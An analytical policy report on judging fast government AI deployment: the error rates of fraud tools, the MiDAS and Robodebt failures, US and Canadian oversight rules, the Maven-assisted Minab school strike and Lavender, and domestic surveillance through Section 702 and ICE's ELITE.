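Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), citing GAO's text, reports that the programme's coordinating council also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. That gap began under Biden and ended before Hegseth signed the AI strategy, so the strategy did not cause it. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. GAO recommended giving the council clear duties and a meeting schedule, and finding the staff. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations.

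The Pentagon had presented Responsible AI as a way to go faster, reasoning that troops adopt systems they trust. In the 2026 memorandum, Hegseth redefined it mainly as avoiding "ideological" models and limits that suppliers place on lawful military uses, and ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" terms. He did not repeal the older principles, but he told the AI office to align all AI guidance with his memorandum.

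His strongest argument for accepting early failures is that "failure accelerates learning". An organisation learns from a failure only if somebody records it and tells the next team. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases, covering 44 contracts and agreements, at the Pentagon and three civilian agencies. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, and officials said their policies did not require it. A team negotiating terms on testing or data rights could therefore have to start from nothing, even if an earlier team had already secured good ones.

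GAO's sample was small and not chosen to represent all federal purchases, and the contracts predated Hegseth's memorandum. All four agencies accepted the recommendation to change their policies. Carrying out that recommendation would do more to improve the Pentagon's "learning speed" than counting log-ins again.

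## Measuring a government AI system by its errors, remedies and results

A benefits office can find out how often its software is wrong far more easily than an army can. The office knows whom the software has flagged, and most of those people can produce payslips to check the result against. It therefore has little excuse for reporting only how many claims the software has processed, a measure similar to the Pentagon's count of log-ins.

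### How a 95% accurate tool can be mostly wrong

Suppose an office handles a million benefit claims a year, and 1% of them, or 10,000, are fraudulent. It buys an AI tool that catches 95% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The supplier could truthfully call this tool 95% accurate, but it flags 9,500 fraudulent claims and 49,500 honest ones, so about five in six flagged claims are honest.

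Statisticians call these wrongly flagged cases false positives. There are so many because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1. Software that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate, so overall accuracy is close to useless here.

Now suppose that three months of testing would cut the false positive rate from 5% to 1%.

| First year | Frauds caught | Honest claims wrongly flagged |
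|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 9,500 | 49,500 |
| Test for three months, then deploy | 7,125 | 7,425 |
| Effect of the delay | 2,375 fewer | 42,075 fewer |

The delay avoids about 18 false positives for every fraud it lets through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to people after the software flags them. If catching a fraud saves $3,000, testing is worthwhile whenever a false positive does more than about $170 worth of harm. A phone call from an official probably does less harm than that to an honest claimant, but two months without rent money does far more. Even after testing, about half of the tool's flags are wrong, so the office should not stop anyone's payments based on a flag alone.

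As in the Pentagon example, the office might also learn from live use. If it found and fixed the fault after three months, the delay would prevent only 12,375 false positives, or about five for each missed fraud. Testing first would then be worthwhile only if each false positive did more than about $580 of harm.

The office can often avoid the choice by running the tool silently for three months, comparing its flags with what staff find but acting on none of them. The office still misses the 2,375 frauds, but it learns how the tool performs on real claims without cutting off anyone's money.

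### When waiting does more harm

For other tools, the calculation gives the opposite result. An agency might have a backlog of 60,000 urgent disability claims that staff cannot reduce because new claims take up all their time. An AI tool could approve 5,000 of them a month. Without testing, 4% of its approvals would be wrong, and three months of testing would reduce that to 1%.

Testing first would prevent 1,800 mistaken approvals, but every claimant in the queue would wait three months longer. That adds up to 180,000 months of waiting, or 100 months for each mistake prevented. The office should probably start now and check a sample of approvals, because it can stop a mistaken payment later, but a claimant who can't afford medicine while waiting may not recover.

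Social Security disability claims have such a backlog. In *AI in Government*, an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders write that 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a decision. They suggest that AI could speed up these decisions by doing a preliminary review of the documents, though they don't cite a trial of it. The argument for haste also depends on the tool being unable to refuse claims. If it could, its errors could deny benefits to sick people, and the case for testing it first would be much stronger.

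### A scorecard

Six questions cover most of what an official, a legislator or a claimant needs to know about a civilian AI system. Each question has a reasonable measure, but a determined agency can game any of these measures.

| Question | What to measure | How an agency can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the service improved? | Time to a correct decision, and money saved after all costs, compared with offices that lack the tool | Count claims processed, or count debts demanded as money saved |
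| How often is it wrong, and who suffers? | Recheck random samples of flagged and unflagged claims, and compare error rates between groups | Report overall accuracy, or count only the errors that people appeal |
| Do people get notice and an appeal? | Share of people who received a reason they understood, days until a human reviews the case, and whether payments continue meanwhile | Send notices to accounts nobody checks, or drop weak cases just before the hearing |
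| Is it legal? | A written opinion on what the system really does, and the number of tribunal defeats on the same point | Leave unwelcome advice in draft, or describe a different system to the lawyers |
| Has an outsider tested it? | Who ran the tests, on what data, and with what results | Choose a friendly tester and easy data, or withhold documents |
| Can staff switch it off? | Hours needed to return to manual work in a drill, and an error rate that triggers a stop | Write a plan, then lose the staff who could carry it out |

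Adding the answers into one total would be a mistake, because a system's speed and popularity with staff could then offset the fact that it is illegal.

### MiDAS

Michigan has unusually clear official figures on what happens when nobody checks a computer system's fraud findings. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency let the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decide many fraud cases by itself. According to Government Technology, the penalty for fraud was four times the amount in question, the highest in the country, and the state collected it from people's wages and tax refunds.

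The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

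About 44,000 fraud findings were reversed in all, and the state refunded $20.8 million. The better-known error rate of 93% is higher, but it comes from an earlier, partial review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. Officials found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 cases in that review, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The later review's 2017 figures are the better guide because they cover every fraud finding from the period that had not gone to appeal.

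In most of the reversals, the agency had overpaid someone who had not meant to cheat, so neither rate means that most of these people were entitled to all the money they had received. The software was therefore much better at spotting overpayments than at judging intent, and the agency used it for both.

The state reversed nearly half of the findings that investigators had looked at, so adding a human does not necessarily solve the problem. Investigators may have received the harder cases, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

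Appeals would have been a very poor measure of these errors. They resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the period. If the agency had counted only successful appeals as errors, its reported error rate could not have exceeded about 7%, even if every claimant had won.

Few people appealed, perhaps partly because many did not learn of the accusation in time. The Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*, a trade union account of a state audit, reports that the computer sent messages to obscure online accounts, often at least six months late. In another review, state auditors told the agency to explain better why it was accusing people (FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). People who did appeal joined a queue for all types of appeals, which peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015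 (FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*, 2016).

### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. Between July 2015 and November 2019, its government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments that it thought it had overpaid. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system divided a person's annual income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the government demanded money unless the person could prove that the report was right.

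Averaging income over the year works for someone with a steady wage. But a worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job, claim benefits and truthfully report no income. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system counts A$1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight on benefits. Some of the alleged debts went back to 2010–11, and few people keep payslips that long. Michigan's reviewers found that the agency there had made a similar error, counting quarterly wages against weeks when the claimant had not earned them.

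The government admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). In June 2026 another judge of the court, Beach, approved a larger settlement and called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". Beach's judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

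Robodebt failed even as a way to save money. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* reports that the government expected to save A$4.7 billion but saved A$406 million and spent A$971 million on the scheme. About 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million under the 2026 settlement, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) now puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion.

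Extra time would have helped only if officials had used it to answer the legal question. In early 2015, a Cabinet committee approved the proposal six weeks after it reached a minister. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but the paper for the committee mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had deliberately misled colleagues who were preparing the paper.

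Outside review also failed. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, concluded that the scheme was operating within the law. The commission found that another senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. Tribunals kept rejecting averaging in individual cases, but the government carried on for another two and a half years. Independent review is therefore worth little unless the reviewer can demand documents and someone acts when the government loses at a tribunal.

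Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address these failures. It wanted agencies to tell people in plain language when they use automated decisions, publish the rules so that experts can check them, and stop collecting debts that are in dispute unless the law expressly allows collection. It also asked the government to consider a body that could audit automated systems, and to give public servants a legal duty to help the Ombudsman.

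MiDAS and Robodebt mostly applied fixed rules that people had written, so they are weak evidence of how often a modern AI model would be wrong. A good model might detect that a claimant's pay is irregular, but it might also make mistakes that are much harder to explain than Robodebt's division by 26. Late notices, slow appeals and missing legal authority can make either kind of system fail.

### The US rules for high-impact AI

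American federal agencies already have rules that cover most of the scorecard. They come from Vought's (2025) *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum usually called M-25-21. Russell Vought runs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. He uses much of the memorandum to push agencies to adopt AI faster, but he also sets conditions for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Vought told agencies to presume that tools that detect benefit fraud are high-impact.

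For such systems, agencies must do seven things:

- test before deployment
- write an impact assessment
- monitor the system in use
- train the people who operate it
- keep suitable human oversight
- offer a timely human review and appeal, where appropriate
- take feedback from users and the public

Agencies had 365 days to document all this, until April 3, 2026, and had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply.

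An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but the agency must publish a summary of each waiver. Small, short pilots are exempt, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems. The independent reviewer of an impact assessment works for the same agency, and the only condition is that the reviewer did not help develop the system.

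Two gaps in M-25-21 matter more in light of Robodebt. Vought reminded agencies to obey the law, but none of the seven practices requires a legal opinion on what the system does. His definition of AI also leaves out software that follows only rules written by people, so a federal agency that copied Robodebt's averaging exactly could probably argue that the memo did not apply.

### What agencies did by the deadline

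For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies and found a mixture of compliance, relabelling and silence when the deadline passed.

Of the agencies that answered, the Department of Veterans Affairs had the most work to do. It filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact systems, including tools that help doctors read colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every system that fell short.

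Other agencies were less convincing. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department listed two high-impact systems but gave no information about appeals. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified some high-impact systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements.

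Five departments had neither posted an updated inventory nor replied. They included Health and Human Services, which runs large benefit programmes, and Homeland Security, whose officers use a face recognition app. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, but agencies had been preparing for similar Biden-era rules since March 2024.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

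Canada's rules are older and in some ways stricter. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system to automate all or part of an administrative decision. The assessment is a questionnaire about the decision, the data, the people affected and the safeguards. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four levels.

Obligations rise with the level. At the lowest level, software may make the decision alone. From the second level up, the department needs an outside or expert review. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments must publish the assessment. Schneier and Sanders present Canada's public disclosures as a model for the United States.

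Canada's approach also fills both of the gaps in M-25-21, because it covers rule-based software and directs departments to consult their lawyers from the start of a project. Its weakness is that each department answers the questions about its own system. Good enough safeguards reduce the risk score by 15%, which can drop a system to a lower level, so an official who wants to avoid the requirement that a human make the decision has a reason to overstate the safeguards. National security systems are exempt, as in the United States.

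### Whether the checks become paperwork

A speed-first official could conclude from the American results that agencies have mainly learned to fill in forms, which is a fair reading of some of those results. Agencies could complete nine fields for each of ninety systems, 810 answers in all, without telling a patient how many tumours the software misses. Filling in the forms also takes staff time away from improving the systems, and the forms can protect an agency from blame without protecting anybody else.

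Some of the relabelling may be honest, though. The Department of Energy, for example, reclassified Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant that seems unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about people's rights. It is also unclear why Veterans Affairs withdrew four systems, since the deadline may have exposed real faults or just prompted some tidying up.

The better answer to the objection is to ask for results instead of descriptions. An outside auditor who rechecked 1,000 randomly chosen flags would know the share of wrong ones to within about three percentage points, and a small team could do this in a few weeks. In Michigan, checking 50 files would almost certainly have shown that most of the computer's own fraud findings were wrong, and the agency could have known this in the first months instead of after nearly two years.

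A long impact assessment is still useful for questions that cannot be answered from a sample, such as whether the law permits the system. But an agency with time for only one should usually choose the sample and publish it.

### Proposals for faster review

Checks are also less of a burden when they take less time. *The 30-Day problem*, an essay by Oxford public policy student Lorna Enow, takes its title from the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new AI models. Enow thinks democracies can move faster without giving up oversight, and so don't have to choose between speed and democracy.

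One of her proposals, which suits the fraud tool well, is to set performance standards in advance and let developers decide how to meet them. If the office had already set a maximum false positive rate and collected past claims with known outcomes, it might test a new tool in one month instead of three. The delay would let through about 790 frauds instead of 2,375 and still avoid about 40,400 false positives. Most of the benefit of testing comes from the lower error rate afterwards, so a quicker test that finds the same faults is nearly always better.

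Enow would also give standing bodies of experts the power to approve systems within limits that elected representatives set, subject to audit and review. That could save each agency from having to find its own specialists, but it would concentrate a lot of power in a few people whom suppliers would try hard to win over, so the audits would have to be rigorous.

Her evidence is weaker. Her example of China choosing a surveillance model on Monday and running it nationwide by Friday is an illustration rather than an actual case, and she does not show how much time any of her reforms has saved. Her suggestion of "regulatory sandboxes", in which agencies try out systems under temporary rules, also needs care in a benefits office because claimants, unlike most companies in a sandbox, have not volunteered. A claimant whose payments stop because of an experiment needs the same notice and appeal as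 anyone else.

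## Judging speed in wartime targeting

An army at war can have a much better reason to hurry than a benefits office. The crew of a mobile missile launcher may drive it out of a tunnel, fire and hide again within minutes, so a targeting decision that takes an hour comes too late to protect the people the missile hits. M in the two-state game can therefore be very large, but so can c, because nobody can compensate the people a mistaken strike kills.

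### How Maven works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, which it was collecting faster than analysts could watch. The Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, now covers most of the path from raw intelligence to a strike:

1. The software gathers satellite images, drone video, radar tracks, intercepted signals and database records on one map.
2. Recognition models mark objects that look like vehicles or launchers. Together with known sites from intelligence databases, these make up a list of possible targets.
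3. For each target, the software suggests a weapon and a unit close enough to use it.
4. Analysts and lawyers review the proposal, a commander approves or rejects it, and the order goes to the unit.

Most of the time is saved in the first three steps, where staff used to copy coordinates between programs and telephone other offices. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes staff planning strikes by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Emelia Probasco's 2024 report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes an Army corps in which about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell of roughly 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

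None of this makes it much quicker to check whether a building's database entry is still accurate. Someone has to compare recent pictures with old ones, or tell software to do it. Once the other steps take minutes, this check becomes the slowest part of the process, and a commander who wants more strikes per day has a reason to cut it short.

### The first day of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A thousand strikes a day is one every 86 seconds. That rate gives an idea of how much checking the campaign required, but not of how long staff spent on each target, since planners can prepare a list well in advance.

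Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victury". In late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Iran might have done far more damage if it still had the weapons it lost, as a defender of the campaign could argue, but the number of strikes is not evidence of that.

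### The school at Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that dates the wall between them to 2013–2016. The school also had its own website.

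The fullest account of what went wrong comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, based on interviews with officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review and summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). US databases still listed the compound as a military site. One analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but had logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Some staff at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, expected Maven to flag stale records. The pace of the opening assault also left less time for further checks.

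Fewer people were left to do those checks, too. The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90% to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. None of them looked at the Minab site before the launch. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take one person about a week without sleep, but it would take ten people 17 hours.

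Speed was of little value against this target because the building had been there for years and, unlike a launcher, could not move. Planners have some reason to hit fixed sites on the first day, because an enemy can empty its bases once the bombing starts. But the attackers chose when the war began, so they could have checked fixed sites beforehand, or left the doubtful ones until later and struck 990 targets instead of 1,000.

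### What is known about AI's part

Semafor's sources blame people and not AI, while Bloomberg's sources blame several things, including too much trust in AI. But in both accounts, people failed to correct an old record. In Bloomberg's account, the record then moved through a very fast system whose users thought it would catch such mistakes.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Even if that is correct, software that works as designed can make a process more dangerous if its users misunderstand what it checks. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag contradictions. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies, which suggests that the missing check was technically possible.

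Early suspicion also fell on Anthropic's model Claude, which the Pentagon used with Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, reports that the Trump administration said in a lawsuit that it used AI from Elon Musk's company to enable strikes on Iran. That statement does not connect the company's model, Grok, to Minab.

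| Claim | Evidence made public | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US forces used AI in the campaign | The Pentagon has acknowledged it | Established |
| Maven listed the school site as a first-day target | Unnamed officials, through Bloomberg | Alleged |
| Staff relied too much on Maven to catch old data | Unnamed officials, through Bloomberg | Alleged |
| Maven malfunctioned | None, and Palantir denies it | Unsupported |
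| Claude chose the school | None, and press reports point the other way | Unsupported |
| A person approved the strike | The opinion of a retired general | Likely but unconfirmed |

Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If he is right, the strike would already have met the standard of human involvement that Bessent announced after the November summit with China. Human approval adds little protection when the person approving sees only the same outdated record.

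As of November 26, the Pentagon had not published its findings on the Minab school. An official told Michigan Public (2026) in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, though Trump said that month he thought Iran had done it. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school, and it gave no public answer. In October, DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, relayed a Bloomberg report that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November 3 elections.

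Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full report could show Iran how the United States picks targets. But Bloomberg's sources said the report had been nearly finished for months, and the Pentagon could remove the sensitive parts. Without the report, Congress has to judge requests for more military AI largely from leaks.

### Lavender in Gaza

Similar questions came up earlier about Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, on a system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that it scored Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

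According to these officers, the person authorising a strike often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They said the army knew from a sample check that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or less than nine days. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone listed.

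The officers also said that for each junior militant, the army at times allowed the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians, often because it bombed the man's home at night. A more accurate Lavender would have made it more likely that the man in the house was a militant, but it would not have saved those civilians.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

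Consistent accounts from six insiders are strong evidence that some units worked this way, but weaker evidence of how common it was. Both sides agree that software helped analysts compile information about suspects. They disagree about whether it scored people and how carefully anyone checked the results. The second question could be settled with logs of how long analysts spent on each name, but not with written rules.

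### What the law requires

The law of armed conflict places three main duties on anyone planning an attack. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, sets them out most fully. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic duties as binding.

- **Distinction:** forces may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian buildings.
- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
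- **Precautions:** they must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose methods that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

Asked about Minab, Hegseth said that "we never target civilians" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His answer addresses intention, but the duty to take precautions also requires verifying the target. The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that the failure to verify it "went beyond mere negligence". Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* takes a similar view of the missing precautions.

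The mission is not a court, and its standard of "reasonable grounds" is much lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, as a source of "unserious nonsense".

Which checks are feasible depends on the time available. A soldier under fire may have seconds, while someone planning a strike on a fixed building may have weeks. Faster software should raise the standard for planned strikes, because the hours it saves on paperwork make more checks feasible. A commander who uses those hours only to add targets gives up the extra checks.

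The evidence of whether an army met these duties is in the record of each strike, which shows what the planners knew, how old their information was, what harm they expected and who checked. A strike count is not enough, because an army that hits 1,000 launchers would report the same number as one that hits 950 launchers and 50 schools. Even a list of civilian deaths would not be enough, because a careful and reasonable mistake can be lawful, while a strike that kills the right man may be unlawful if it also destroys an apartment block full of people.

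### The case that AI makes strikes more precise

People were hitting the wrong buildings long before Maven. In 1999, American bombs struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because intelligence officers had used outdated maps and databases that still listed the embassy at its old address. Software that checked each target against current maps might well have prevented that strike and the one at Minab. Supporters of military AI can fairly argue that better software would make targeting safer than it was.

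Speed can save lives when it lets an army destroy a launcher before it fires or warn its own troops in time. Shinde (2026), in the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, also argues that machines do not tire or act from rage or revenge. He writes that Maven makes targeting decisions ten times as fast "without sacrificing analytical judgement". The gain in speed is easy to measure, but he offers no evidence that judgement is preserved, and Bloomberg's account of Minab gives reason to doubt it.

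In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute object to using human performance as the standard at all. They argue that AI fails in ways that are unpredictably different from human failures. They want military AI to meet the kind of risk limits that engineers apply to nuclear plants, and they want democratic institutions, not technologists, to decide how much risk is acceptable.

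Comparing a new targeting system with human analysts is the natural way to choose between them. But a fast system can repeat an error from one bad record or faulty model across hundreds of targets before anyone notices, which a slow team of analysts could hardly do. An average error rate doesn't show this risk, so it makes sense to limit the worst case as well.

### Data that could settle it

An army could test the claim by comparing strikes on similar targets with and without AI, with fixed buildings and moving launchers compared separately. It would need to know how often the target matched its description in the file, how many civilians and friendly soldiers died, and how many launchers it destroyed before they fired. Totals matter as well as rates, because if AI halves the civilian deaths per strike but leads the army to carry out ten times as many strikes, five times as many civilians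 die.

Auditors could start by rechecking a random sample of the 13,000 targets in Iran. If they checked 300 and found every one correctly identified, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the total were wrong, which would still allow for up to 130 mistaken strikes.

In exercises, trainers could slip known schools and clinics into a list of proposed targets and count how many of them reviewers catch when given 20 seconds, two minutes or ten minutes per target. If reviewers catch almost all of them in two minutes, there is little reason to require ten. If they approve nearly everything in 20 seconds, their approval at that speed is a formality. Hegseth's January memorandum already requires monthly figures on cycle time for its main AI projects. The Pentagon could report the exercise results alongside those figures, giving Congress the details in secret and publishing the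 totals later.

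## Checking what fast deployment does to privacy and free expression at home

Software that combines satellite images, intercepted signals and old databases to find a missile launcher works much like software that combines health records, addresses and face scans to find a person. Palantir, the company behind Maven, also supplies tools that US immigration officers use to find people to deport.

### Why cheap analysis matters

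American privacy law mostly limits how agencies collect information, and places far fewer limits on how they analyse it. For decades, the expense of analysis provided some of the protection that the law did not. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to put together one person's addresses, bank transfers, travel and social media posts. Profiling a million people would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 full-time staff for a year. The agency would have to choose whom to look at, and would usually choose people it had some reason to suspect. If software can do the job for five cents a person, the agency could profile all million people for $50,000 and would no longer have to choose among them.

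Combined records also reveal more than separate ones. A phone's location at night shows where the owner lives, and its location at other times may show which church, clinic or political meeting they went to.

Agencies are acquiring AI quickly. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reported 51 uses in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and Customs and Border Protection reported 83, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the FBI went from 19 uses to 50. Some of these tools only help with paperwork, so the totals are a poor measure of harm.

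### Gaps in US law

Agencies can buy some data that they would need a warrant to demand. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. Data brokers, which collect and resell personal information, offer similar histories gathered from phone apps. Federal agencies have argued that the ruling does not cover data sold on the open market. The House passed a bill in April 2024 to bar agencies from buying such data without a court order, but it did not become law.

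Records that a business holds about its customers have weak constitutional protection too. In two cases from the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people cannot expect privacy in bank records or in the phone numbers they dial, because they have shared them with a company. *Carpenter* made an exception to this "third-party doctrine" but otherwise left it in place. In September 2026, Cushing, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, relayed a 404 Media investigation which found that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police. The police then stop drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime.

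The limits on linking government databases are also weak. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the sharing of personal records between agencies, but it allows any "routine use" that an agency has announced and considers compatible with its reason for collecting the data. It protects only citizens and permanent residents. A 1988 amendment regulates computer matching, but mainly for benefits and federal payrolls. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to remove "information silos", or barriers to sharing data, to find waste and fraud.

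### Section 702 after it lapsed

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI can then search the collected messages for the American's communications without a warrant, and the American has few ways of finding out, as an article on Techdirt explains.

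The law lapsed on June 12, 2026, but the collection continues because a special court had approved a one-year certification in March. Companies must comply until the certification expires, which the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, says will happen on March 17, 2027.

Three senior officials, including the attorney general and the head of the CIA, asked Congress in November to restore the law and warned that delay would put lives at risk. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the law. Negotiators had not settled the matter by November 18. Guariglia (2026) explains in *The 702 Ultimatum* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, would rather lose the law than renew it without a warrant rule.

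The government credits Section 702 with information behind more than 60% of the president's daily briefing, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). That is a good argument for collecting foreigners' messages, but it has little bearing on the warrant dispute, which concerns only later searches of those messages for information about Americans.

The FBI made 7,413 of those searches in 2025, or about 20 a day, compared with 119,383 in 2022. The 94% fall suggests that many of the earlier searches were unnecessary, and it makes a warrant rule look more practical. Officials object that a search is often most useful early in an investigation, before they have the evidence a judge would want. The number rose by 34% from 2024 to 2025, however, an increase the director of national intelligence's office called slight.

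AI could make this count less informative. The law defines a query as using search terms to retrieve communications, so a language model that read the whole database and summarised anything suspicious might not be making a query about an American.

### Finding people to deport

Fortune (2026) reports that ELITE, a tool Palantir built for ICE, draws on data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and from other government databases. Tech Policy Press, citing a user guide that 404 Media obtained, describes ELITE as a map of possible deportation targets, with a file on each person and a "confidence score" for their address. Palantir also has a $30 million contract to build ImmigrationOS, a platform for tracking immigrants' movements.

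The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, lists its AI tools in a public inventory. Its entries for ELITE, listed as *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, and for *Mobile Fortify* and *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* give these benefits and risk ratings:

| Tool | Use | Benefit DHS expects | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELITE | Extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants | Less manual work and better leads | Presumed high-impact, then "determined not high-impact" |
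| Mobile Fortify | Compares faces and fingerprints with agency records | Faster identification in the field | High-impact |
| Tip processing | Summarises and sorts tips from the public | Quicker action on urgent tips | Not high-impact |

These are plausible gains for officers, but mostly in speed. ELITE's rating exempts it from the testing, monitoring and appeals that Vought's memorandum requires for high-impact AI. FedScoop found that DHS had made heavy use of this exemption. An ICE official has testified that the agency uses ELITE to find neighbourhoods to raid, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*, though DHS could argue that the software only reads addresses and that officers make the decisions. Even if a score of 90 meant a 90% chance that the address was right, 1,000 visits to addresses with that score would take officers to about 100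 wrong homes.

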